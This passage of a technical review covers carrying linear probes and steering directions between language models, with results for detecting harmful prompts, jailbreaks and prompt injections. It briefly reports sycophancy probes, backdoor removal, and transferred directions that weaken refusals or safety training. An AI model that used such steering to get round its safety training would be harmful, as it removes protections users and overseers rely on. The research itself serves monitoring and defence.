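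The probe had four main tasks: distinguishing harmful from benign requests in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest (after training on another benchmark, JailbreakBench), true from false answers in TruthfulQA, and hard from easy problems in MATH-500. The table gives medians over the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma models.

| Task | Mean-difference probe trained on target | Mean-difference probe from another model | Retention | Logistic probe from another model |
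|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |

On the other 18 pairs, all between families, retention for mean-difference probes was 99.0%, 96.5%, 86.6% and 94.4%. So a rotation fitted on a few hundred unrelated sentences preserves most of what these probes detect.

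Transfer works least well on TruthfulQA. The 86% retention is relative to a mean-difference probe on the target model. A logistic probe does better on that task, and relative to it retention is 74%. The result also depends on the layer. When the probes were halfway through the layers instead of three fifths of the way, retention was only 59% on TruthfulQA but stayed above 96% on the other three tasks.

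A text-only classifier needs no transfer, so it is a useful comparison. Alpman and Altun trained two on the same JailbreakBench prompts, one based on word frequencies and one on a small sentence-embedding model. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.59 on XSTest and the embedding classifier scored 0.73, against 0.97 for the transferred probe. They also ran a test of prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions) in which the training and test prompts came from the same collection. Both text classifiers reached 0.996 on that test, slightly above the transferred probe.

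A probe trained directly on the target model can also match the transferred probe with few labelled examples. It needed at most four on XSTest, about 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available, since running them through the new model takes little compute. Transfer is for cases where the texts have been deleted, can't be shared for privacy reasons, or were never available because an outside vendor trained the probe.

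### Rotation against anchored probes

Alpman and Altun also tried the anchored probes of Bakker and Louizos, which use every layer, on the same four tasks. The median AUROC across pairs was 0.71 with anchors and 0.82 with rotation for logistic probes, and 0.71 and 0.88 for mean-difference probes. Anchored probes trained on the target model reached 0.75 to 0.98, so the implementation appears sound.

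These transfer results are much weaker than the averages of 0.84 to 0.99 that Bakker and Louizos reported for trivia and safety. One reason may be that Bakker and Louizos chose the most promising source model for each target, whereas Alpman and Altun's figures are for a typical pair. The tasks also differed. Layers with large activations dominate the angles in an anchored probe, but putting all layers on the same scale raised the logistic result only to 0.74.

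The gap between rotated and anchored probes is widest at a realistic threshold. With 5% false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts, the rotated mean-difference probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the anchored one caught 41%. For the logistic probes, the figures were 51% and 6%. A mean-difference probe trained on the target model caught 86%.

Those figures use a threshold set on XSTest's own safe prompts. When Alpman and Altun set it on benign prompts from a different collection, the false-alarm rate on XSTest rose from 5% to 31%. The rate for the probe trained on the target model was 27%, so most of the error came from the change of prompts rather than the change of model. Long documents gave a similar result. When an injected instruction was in a text of about 4,000 tokens, transferred probes trained on short prompts fell to between 0.72 and 0.76, but probes trained on short prompts in the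 target model reached only 0.77.

### Why mean differences travel better

Logistic probes favour directions in which texts of the same class vary little, and those directions match poorly between models. Alpman and Altun split the variation within each class into its principal directions and measured how well each lined up with its translation in the other model. High-variance directions lined up better than low-variance ones in all 120 combinations of model pair and task.

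Moving gradually from a probe that fully adjusts for within-class variation to the plain mean difference raised retention from 28% to 86% on TruthfulQA and from 48% to 95% on MATH-500. The last step lowered the TruthfulQA probe's AUROC on its own model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised the transferred score from 0.81 to 0.82. Tuning a probe to do as well as possible on its own model can therefore make it transfer less well.

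More training data can have the same effect. With the adjustment kept near full strength, increasing the number of labelled TruthfulQA examples from 30 to 300 raised the AUROC on the probe's own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the AUROC after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples presumably fitted the probe more closely to directions specific to the source model.

Two of Alpman and Altun's predictions failed. They expected logistic probes to transfer worse when more of their weight lay outside the main directions spanned by the anchors, but found no such relationship. They also expected the advantage of mean differences over ordinary tuned logistic probes to shrink with more training data, but it didn't clearly shrink on any task.

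The mean difference is a good choice only if it works on the old model. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, mean-difference probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached only 0.60 to 0.89, while probes that partly adjusted for within-class variation reached 0.96 to 0.98. Logistic probes also transferred better than mean-difference probes in one of Alpman and Altun's own tests, where they trained on one collection of prompt injections and tested on another. An engineer who still has labels for the old model can check how well the mean difference works on it before choosing.

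Combining probes from several source families helps a little. Alpman and Altun rotated mean-difference directions from several other families into the target's coordinates and averaged them. On TruthfulQA, this raised the typical AUROC from 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.87 for a mean-difference probe trained on the target. They also carried probes through an intermediate model, using two rotations fitted on separate anchors. This kept at least 96% of the direct transfer's margin over chance in the typical case, but only 47% in the worst case.

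### Maps that fit better and transfer worse

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, so one would expect something more flexible to do better. Alpman and Altun tried several alternatives.

Ridge regression can use any matrix B. It minimizes Σ|Bxᵢ − yᵢ|² plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of B, and the solution is

B = M(Σxᵢxᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Ridge regression shrinks weak directions more than strong ones. In the example with four anchors, a penalty of λ = 2 scales the stronger pair of directions by 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and the weaker pair by 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The rotation scales both pairs by 1.

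Whitening first rescales each model's centred anchor activations so that they vary equally in every direction. A rotation then aligns the two rescaled sets, and the result is stretched back to the old model's proportions. Alpman and Altun also tried neural networks and kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships.

The table shows how well each map reproduced the old model's activations on anchors left out of the fitting, and how well the mean-difference probes worked afterwards. The "match" is the average cosine between the translated and real activations, and the AUROC is averaged over the four tasks.

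| Map | Match, 600 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | Match, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 | – | – |
| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Procrustes plus a small network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.849 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

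Every alternative matched the old activations better than Procrustes did but produced worse probes. A shortage of anchors doesn't explain this. The 600-anchor and 20,000-anchor figures come from separate runs, but in the run that varied only the number of anchors, ridge improved only from 0.867 to 0.870.

Alpman and Altun attribute the result to shrinkage. About 97% of the variance in the 20,000 anchors lay in the strongest quarter of directions, so a map can get the rest badly wrong with little effect on its overall fit. The ridge map kept 88% of the signal in the strongest quarter and only 12% in the weakest. But 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight, and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's, lay outside the strongest quarter. If a probe puts equal weight on one strong and one weak direction, this shrinkage changes its weights from (1, 1) to (0.88, 0.12), tilting it by 37°. A rotation would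 scale both directions equally.

This is compatible with the success of mean-difference probes, even though they put less weight on low-variance directions than logistic probes do. A mean difference weights each direction in proportion to how far the classes differ along it. Logistic probes give low-variance directions more weight than this, and ridge maps give weak directions less. Both changes seem to hurt transfer.

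The shrinkage did less damage than the cosines suggest. With 20,000 anchors, the rotated direction had an average cosine of 0.43 with the target's own mean difference, while the alternatives had cosines of 0.07 to 0.14. But a direction with a low cosine can still work well. In Alpman and Altun's data, the rotated direction on MATH-500 had a cosine of about 0.13 with the target's and still retained 95% of its performance. Measured by the separation between classes in standard deviations, Procrustes averaged 2.17 and the alternatives 1.78 to 2.03, so the rotation was better by only 7% to 22%.

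The choice of anchors may matter more than the choice of map. Alpman and Altun used ridge regression to predict the old probe's score directly from the new model's activation, without a map. With the same penalty, the scores are identical to those from a ridge map followed by the probe, because both steps are linear. With SQuAD sentences as anchors, direct prediction reached 0.850, close to the ridge map's 0.846. With unlabelled texts similar to those in each task, it reached 0.903, about the same as Procrustes at 0.902. So ridge regression does worse when the anchors are unlike the texts the probe is used on, presumably because the anchors' activations barely vary along the directions the probe uses.

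### Comparison with covariance harmonization

The whitened rotation is the closest of these maps to covariance harmonization in biology. CovBat matches the spread of the data along shared principal components. Complete whitening goes further by giving the translated anchors the same variances and correlations as the old model's anchors.

But matching the covariance doesn't determine the rotation. After whitening, both clouds of anchors have the same spread in every direction, so rotating one of them by any amount doesn't affect the match. Only the pairing of texts can determine the right rotation. A method that uses just the two distributions could match every variance and correlation and still map directions in one model to the wrong directions in the other, which would make the probe useless.

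Even with the right pairs, whitening lowered the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.851. Whitening equalizes the spread by stretching each model's weakest directions the most, and 600 anchors are too few to estimate well how much to stretch thousands of coordinates. CovBat had an easier task in the Alzheimer's study, which had only 62 measurements, each with the same meaning at every site. It may help there, but it would be risky for carrying a probe to another model family.

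### Choosing the anchor texts

Using more varied anchors made little difference on the four main tasks but helped considerably on prompt injections from an unfamiliar collection. When Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with an equal mix of prose, computer code, dialogue and text in ten languages, the AUROC on these injections rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for mean-difference probes and from 0.84 to 0.94 for logistic probes. Both types of probe also did better with this mix than with 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Tests with one kind of text at a time suggest that the dialogue and multilingual texts were responsible for the improvement, though dialogue alone lowered performance on TruthfulQA.

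Unlabelled texts from the task itself further raised the average over the four main tasks, from 0.88 to 0.90, and TruthfulQA from 0.81 to 0.86. Some of the TruthfulQA gain comes from using the same question-and-answer template in the anchors and the test.

Haxby and colleagues found something similar in brain scans. Rotations fitted on scans of people watching a film, which shows many kinds of scene, worked more widely than rotations fitted on scans of people viewing pictures from a few categories.

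Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found a stronger dependence on the anchors. They trained text classifiers on the output of one embedding model (a model that turns a text into a single vector), then applied them to another model's output through a linear map with a shift. When they fitted the map on the classifier's own training texts, accuracy usually fell by less than three percentage points. When they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews instead, accuracy was 71–86% on news topics, compared with 92–93% for the original classifiers, and 58–66% on question types, compared with 95–97%. Adding 128 texts from the task to the generic ones raised accuracy on question types to 81–87%.

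Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. A loss of 30 points or more on question types is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They used flexible maps, which depended most on the anchors in Alpman and Altun's tests, so a rotation might have lost less.

*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) tests a more demanding kind of map, which lets a Gemma-3 model read inputs prepared for a Gemma-2 model. These maps worked on the input type and task used to fit them but failed on others. In 14 of 16 tests with speech from an unfamiliar encoder, the transcripts were almost entirely wrong. A probe may still work through a map that fails these tests, because ranking texts by one score requires the map to preserve far less of the activation than producing a correct sentence does.

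### Other experiments with linear maps

Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well with ridge maps, although ridge maps did worse than rotations for Alpman and Altun. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Retention was between 81% and 91% in all 12 combinations of model pair and property. It was lower, at 65% to 79%, when measured as separation between the classes, because the target's own probes were close to the top of the AUROC scale. Alpman and Altun's ridge maps retained roughly 65% on TruthfulQA with 600 anchors. The number of anchors probably doesn't explain the difference between the papers, since adding more barely helped Alpman and Altun's ridge maps. The two papers also differ in prompt format, layer and type of probe.

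Lee and Kondor used ridge regression, fitted on unlabelled texts, to carry 11 safety-related probes from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. Their control was a model with random weights, whose activations reflect the words in a text but nothing learned from training.

| Property | On Qwen2.5-7B | Moved to Qwen2.5-14B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to a random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
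| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Probes for four of the five properties transferred to Mistral nearly as well as they did within the Qwen family. The probe for jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) did not. Its score also fell to 0.84 on a Qwen model specialized for code, so the difference in family may not be the whole reason. Perhaps models recognize jailbreaks differently because their safety training differed, though the experiment can't show that.

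For toxicity and sentiment, Lee and Kondor report that the transferred probes did at least as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model. The corresponding number in Alpman and Altun's tests was far smaller, at 4 to 57. Much of the gap may come from the comparison probes, because Alpman and Altun used either a mean-difference probe or a logistic probe, whichever did better, and mean-difference probes need few examples.

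Lee and Kondor's map predicts only the directions that the probes in their collection read, and ignores the rest of the activation. This restriction changes nothing for those probes, since linear regression predicts each direction separately, but it matters for a new probe. Lee and Kondor left a probe for privacy violations out of a collection of eight others, then moved it to Mistral. It scored 0.93 with a map of the whole activation but only 0.68 with the restricted map. They count this in favour of the restricted map, because the whole map can make an untested probe look as if the collection covers it. But the 0.93 was measured against real labels, so the probe did work on Mistral, and its low score came from the restricted map.

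They also used the transferred probes to choose the safest of eight replies to each prompt. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 74% to 58% on Mistral and from 40% to 20% on a smaller Qwen model.

Transfer is probably easier between models of different sizes in the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that small and large models learn very similar representations, and used linear maps with a shift to move sparse autoencoders from one to the other.

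One of Gorbett and Jana's experiments seems to contradict the successful transfers from middle layers. They mapped Qwen2.5-7B's activations into Llama-3-8B's coordinates and used Llama's output layer to predict the next word. With final-layer activations, the combination answered 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly, the same as Qwen on its own. With activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network, it answered none correctly. They conclude that linear compatibility between models exists only in the last layer or two.

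The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Llama's output layer normally takes only final-layer activations, so that layer would probably also fail on Llama's own activations from halfway through the model. Alpman and Altun's probes used activations from three fifths of the way through, and Sadeghi and Becker's used activations from a little before halfway. Both transferred well because a probe trained on a middle layer needs only one direction from that layer.

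Very small models may transfer less well. In an informal experiment, a researcher moved topic, toxicity and sentiment classifiers from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B through linear maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. Accuracy was about 71% for topic, 64% for toxicity and close to chance for sentiment. Between Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the same approach reached 97% for topic. Besides using smaller models, the experiment differed from those with stronger results by mapping between families with regressions rather than rotations. It also reported accuracy, which a shift in the scores could have lowered without lowering the AUROC.

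### When the label depends on the model

Whether a prompt elicits sycophancy depends on the model, unlike whether a request is harmful. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict sycophancy, labelling a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to match the user's stated view. Logistic probes scored 0.82 on the model they were trained on and 0.62 on another, while mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

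To find out why, they took the prompts in which the user's stated view went against both models' own answers, and tested each old probe on its own model but with the other model's labels, which involves no translation. The mean-difference probe's AUROC still fell from 0.91 to 0.80, and translating the probe to the other model lowered the AUROC by only another 0.002. The direction had carried over almost perfectly, but the two models often gave in to the user on different prompts, so even a perfect copy of the old probe would predict the old model's behavior rather than the new one's. The models' labels agreed 70% of the time (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

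Disagreement over labels accounted for only half of the much larger drop that logistic probes showed on the same prompts, from 0.91 to 0.53. Across all 300 test prompts, where κ was 0.53, it accounted for about a third of the mean-difference probe's loss. The exact shares are uncertain because these results cover only four models and 32 distinct claims.

Sadeghi and Becker had more success with another label that depends on the model. Before a model answered a trivia question, their probe predicted whether it would fail to give a correct answer in six attempts. In most positive cases, the model declined to answer. Retention between families was 89% to 96%, higher than for truthfulness or sentiment. The models agreed more often on this label, with a κ of 0.56 to 0.65, probably because obscure questions are hard for all of them.

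## Carrying a steering direction to another model

A direction that works as a probe on a new model may not steer it, because steering also depends on how the later layers respond to the change in activations. Moving a steering direction between models also requires a different formula from moving a probe, even when both start as the same vector.

### Two transfer rules

Steering directions and probe weights convert differently between coordinate systems, as a change of units shows. A distance of 3 metres becomes 300 centimetres, while a price of €5 per metre becomes €0.05 per centimetre. A steering direction converts like the distance, because it is an amount to move along each coordinate, while a probe's weights convert like the price, because each one is the change in score per unit of a coordinate.

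Suppose a map takes an activation h in model A to Mh + b in model B. If a researcher adds δ to h, the mapped activation becomes M(h + δ) + b. This differs from the original by Mδ, since the offset b cancels. The steering rule is therefore

δ_B = Mδ_A

To use A's probe on B, the researcher needs a reverse map N, which takes an activation h′ in B back into A's coordinates. The probe's score there is w·(Nh′), which equals (Nᵀw)·h′, so the probe rule is

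w_B = Nᵀw_A

This is the formula given earlier for Procrustes maps. If the reverse map has its own offset, that offset only adds a constant to every score.

Let M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map halves the first and doubles the second. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) when carried over as a steering direction and (0.5, 2) when carried over as a probe. Their cosine is about 0.47, so they are 62° apart.

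The old probe gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 4. In the new model that activation is (6, 0.5), and the weights (0.5, 2) also give it a score of 4. The weights (2, 0.5) would give it 12.25, because the original first coordinate would count 16 times as much as the second. The rules for converting probes and steering directions are also consistent with each other. Adding (1, 1) in the old model raises the old probe's score by 2, the same amount that adding (2, 0.5) in the new model raises the new probe's score.

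For a rotation, the reverse map is the transpose of the forward map, so transposing the reverse map gives back the original rotation, and the two rules give the same direction. They differ only when the map stretches some directions more than others, as ridge maps and other general matrices do.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues needed both rules to move sparse autoencoders between models. An autoencoder uses one set of vectors to compute features from an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from those features. The first set transfers by the rule for probes, and the second by the rule for steering directions.

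### Three models and a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker carried both probes and steering directions between the same models, using a separate rule for each. Their directions come from the family described at the start, which runs from a discriminant that adjusts for within-class variation to the plain mean difference. They used a direction near the discriminant end as the probe and the mean difference for steering. The choice of direction affects steering: within each model, a direction close to the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

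Stronger steering changes behaviour more, but it also disrupts unrelated text more. To compare directions fairly, the researchers used the KL divergence to measure how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they took the divergence that the model's own mean difference produced at a modest strength. They then compared every direction's effect at the strength that produced the same divergence.

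The steering strength therefore does not carry over with the direction. This is unsurprising, because a typical activation at the layers used has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

For truthfulness, the measure was how far steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, the model received the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure was the odds of positive against negative words. The third concept, "unknown", is the earlier label for trivia questions that a model can't answer. Steering towards it makes the model answer "I don't know" more often, and the measure was the number of extra abstentions on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts.

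In the table, the first figure is the probe's retention. The second is the steering effect of the mean difference carried over from the original model, divided by the effect of the new model's own mean difference.

| From → to | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81%, 64% | 89%, 93% | 92%, 40% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89%, 44% | 86%, 72% | 92%, 57% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83%, 54% | 91%, 65% | 89%, 30% |
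| Qwen → Gemma | 88%, 53% | 91%, 70% | 91%, 40% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91%, 62% | 91%, 70% | 95%, 32% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89%, 69% | 91%, 81% | 96%, 79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, steering kept less of its effectiveness than probing did in 11 of 12 cases when carried to another model. Kim and Han's anchored directions kept a similar share of the effect that Mistral's own directions had.

Nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, though, by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. They required at least 80% to call a concept strongly shared and less than 50% to call it weakly shared, and most of the steering results fall in between. Two sentiment cases count as shared for both probing and steering, and one case (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) counts as shared for probing only. Sadeghi and Becker describe the overall pattern as a tendency, which seems right because the 12 cases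 come from only three models, and each model takes part in eight of them.

The two percentages also measure different things. Steering kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases, but in only nine when the probes are judged by the separation between classes, which lowers their retention. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

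The "unknown" results look even weaker when compared with a random direction. On Qwen's uncertain errors, the model's own direction raised abstentions by 30 percentage points, the direction carried from Llama by 12, and a random direction with the same side effect by 9. A random direction may therefore account for most of the 40% of the effect that Llama's direction reproduced. The direction carried from Gemma raised abstentions by 24 points, clearly more than the random direction did.

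### Using the wrong rule

Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the rules on purpose. When they carried probes into Gemma, retention was −10% to 17% with the steering rule, compared with 86% to 91% with the probe rule. When they carried Gemma's mean differences into the other models, the probe rule preserved −13% to 7% of the steering effect, compared with 62% to 81% for the steering rule. Using the wrong rule mattered less between Llama and Qwen. Presumably the maps to and from Gemma stretch some directions far more than others.

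A Procrustes map, for which the rules agree, carried probes about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of the 12 cases. It did worse in the other two, which carried sentiment probes into Gemma, retaining 57% and 76% while the ridge maps retained 86% and 91%. Steering with the Procrustes map was not tested, so it isn't known whether a rotation is also good enough for steering.

The Gemma results also show why the angle between a carried direction and the new model's own can mislead about how well the carried one steers. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they shifted sentiment the right way, with 72% and 70% of the mean difference's effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment. The carried vectors pointed away from those and partly along the ones that affect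 sentiment.

### When the map has already seen the concept

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report almost perfect transfer. They carried directions for 11 concepts between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the steering rule and a matrix fitted by least squares. For seven of the concepts, they asked 50 two-option questions and measured the probability the model gave to the option expressing the concept. For corrigibility (openness to human correction), Llama-2's probability for that option was 63.8% unsteered, 91.2% with its own direction and 91.4% with a direction carried from either other model.

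This agreement probably results from the design of the main test, which fitted the map on the same positive and negative texts that define the concept. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, least squares can generally match every target activation exactly. The map then turns the source model's average difference between positive and negative texts into the target model's, however differently the two models represent the concept. The procedure would also save no work, because anyone who has run those labelled texts through the target model can compute its direction directly.

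A second test is more informative because the map was fitted on texts about a different concept. The carried directions still raised the probability of the intended option in 38 of 42 cases. When the models wrote free-form answers and GPT-4o mini scored them for the same concepts, the score rose in only 26 of 42 cases. The difference between the tests is clearest for two emotions. The table gives the average rise in rating, on a scale of 0 to 10, across the six ordered pairs of models.

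| Direction | Happiness | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Carried, map fitted on texts about the same emotion | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Carried, map fitted on texts about another concept | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that one linear transformation works across concepts. The emotion ratings suggest that it works only partly. Similarly, probes did worse when the anchor texts were unlike the task. But the ratings are noisy, and the strength of each emotion direction was set by hand.

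The controls were a random matrix and, between the two Llama models, which have the same width, no map at all. Both usually moved the probabilities towards 50%, as if the model were guessing, so the fitted map clearly makes a difference. But this shift also means that a higher probability is not always evidence of steering. On questions about coordinating with other AI systems, Qwen2 gave the intended option a probability of 9% unsteered, 11% with its own direction and about 50% with a random map.

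Huang and colleagues also report that directions that weaken a model's safety training carry over between models, including from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. The texts used to fit the map in that test again included the concept's own texts.

### Between sizes of one family

Chen and colleagues used maps fitted on general web text to carry steering directions between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty when one failed to undo the other. Each direction was meant to make the model answer English prompts in one of 20 languages. They computed it as the average activation on text in that language minus the average on English text.

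The steering method set an activation's component along the direction to its average value on text in the target language. That average was measured again in the new model, so this method also requires running some example text through that model.

Averaged over the 20 languages, the 2B model answered 163 prompts in the intended language 54% of the time when steered with its own directions and 29% of the time with the 9B model's. The 9B model did so 32% of the time with its own directions and 22% with the 2B model's. Without steering, both models almost never answered in the intended language.

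These averages hide a sharp split between languages.

| Language | 2B, own | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, own | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, probably because the map was trained on too little Hungarian or Latvian to learn where the relevant directions go. In the French row, the 9B model's own direction barely worked, while the one carried over from the smaller model worked well. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. A model's own direction is therefore not always an upper limit on how well a carried direction can work, and comparison with a poor one can make the carried direction look better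 than it is.

Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these directions at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, and the map's training data contained no chat formatting.

### Learned and nonlinear maps

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps, including autoencoders, to carry interventions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They tested this on two safety tasks: removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and refusing harmful prompts. They report that small models can help align larger ones. In a harder task, the models' useful knowledge was tied to a backdoor, and the intervention had to remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge. They also propose using a map between a base model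 and its fine-tuned version to switch between the two models' behaviours.

If the map between the models is nonlinear, a steering vector from the old model no longer becomes a single vector in the new one, because the change it produces depends on where the activation starts. Suppose the map squares a coordinate. Raising that coordinate from 1 to 2 in the old model raises it from 1 to 4 in the new one, a change of 3. Raising it from 3 to 4 produces a change from 9 to 16, which is 7.

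*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by recomputing the steering change for every prompt. The method translates the new model's activation into the space of the model that has the steering vector, adds the vector there, and translates the resulting change back. The translation builds each layer's activation from a mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt.

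They compared the map with simpler ones on 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In a steering test that weakened refusals, it beat the alternatives by a wide margin on all three sets of prompts. The gain was smaller for hallucination probes, which had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 after transfer, against 0.65 to 0.66 for a version that paired layers by relative depth. This is some evidence that a better map helps steering more than probing.

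### Reuse without a map

A steering direction may need no translation between models in the same line. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a direction for self-reflection in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by comparing activations where the model paused to check or reconsider its work with activations at ordinary steps. Keywords such as "wait" don't reliably identify these pauses, so they restarted the model ten times from each of 541 candidate points and kept only the 36 where it paused again at least eight times.

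Steering away from reflection raised the model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 60.8% to 78.4%. They then applied the same vector, unchanged, to two other 1.5B models with the Qwen architecture. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning rose from 66.2% to 81.6%, and DeepScaleR from 72.6% to 81.2%. (The smaller gains in the abstract, 5 and 6 points, are relative to an earlier steering method.)

The paper attributes the transfer to a shared architecture and similar reasoning data. Descent from a common ancestor model would explain it better, since separately trained models have unrelated internal coordinates even when their architectures match. The paper didn't build a direction from either of the other two models for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the possible effect survived the transfer.

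Steering also shortened the reasoning, so part of the gain may have come from more answers finishing within the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model scored only 18% unsteered and 50% steered. Testing a random direction on the two other models would have helped to show how much the particular direction mattered. The earlier method's vector is a partial check, because it improved both models by less.

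Even within a lineage, a stable direction can change in its effect on behaviour, as Heidari and colleagues found for evaluation awareness.

### A close match that did not help

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, used a linear map to translate whole activations, rather than a single steering direction, from Pythia-160M. They inserted the translated activations into Pythia-410M while it answered questions that required several steps of reasoning. Both models split text into the same tokens, so the activations could be paired exactly. The map appeared to fit very well, with an average cosine of 0.97 between the translated and real activations after scaling to length 1.

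| What the larger model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model, in place of the passage | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| Translated activations, in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |

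Adding the translated activations at low strength made no reliable difference, and using them as replacements destroyed the model's performance. The last row shows that insertion itself was harmless. The translated vectors were also too short (about 0.85 instead of 69), but correcting their length barely helped.

The failure to improve on 8.8% is weak evidence against transfer. The larger model already had the whole question and passage, and the smaller model's text didn't help it either, so the smaller model may have had nothing useful to add. The damage from replacement is stronger evidence, because a cosine similarity of 0.97 was evidently not high enough for the later layers to function properly.

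Cosines can be this high just because all activations share a large component, like the earlier vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). The map also explained about 88% of the variance, but a few strong directions can account for most of that, as they did in Alpman and Altun's tests.

Replacing whole activations can partly work. Chen and colleagues ran the first layers of Pythia-70M, translated the resulting activations, and finished the computation in Pythia-160M. The prediction loss was 27% higher than Pythia-160M's own, so performance clearly declined but did not collapse. One difference is that their map learned to reproduce activations at full length.

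*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that similarity between activations did not reliably predict whether inserting them into another model would work. It covered three pairs of models, with only 30 trials per condition for each pair. In the successful trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, the output was usually related to the original question but did not answer it. None of these experiments tested a single steering direction. Steering with one leaves most of the new model's activation in place, so the map has to carry over much less information.

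### Biology only reads

Biologists never write harmonized data back into the organism, so there is no comparable test of their harmonization methods. In the earlier ComBat example, the correction changed a gene reading from 9 to 7.4 but left the amount of RNA in the cell the same. Researchers judge such a correction by what they can predict from the corrected data, such as the scanner or the diagnosis. They test causes in separate experiments, by giving drugs or switching off genes. A harmonization method's success in biology is therefore no evidence that it can carry a steering direction to another model.

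ComBat's arithmetic can still supply a steering direction for the new model if the ratio used for probes is inverted. The correction described earlier multiplies each probe weight by the old standard deviation divided by the new one, so each steering component is multiplied by the new standard deviation divided by the old. If an update triples a coordinate, its probe weight falls to a third and its steering component triples. Using the probe formula for steering would make that component nine times too small.

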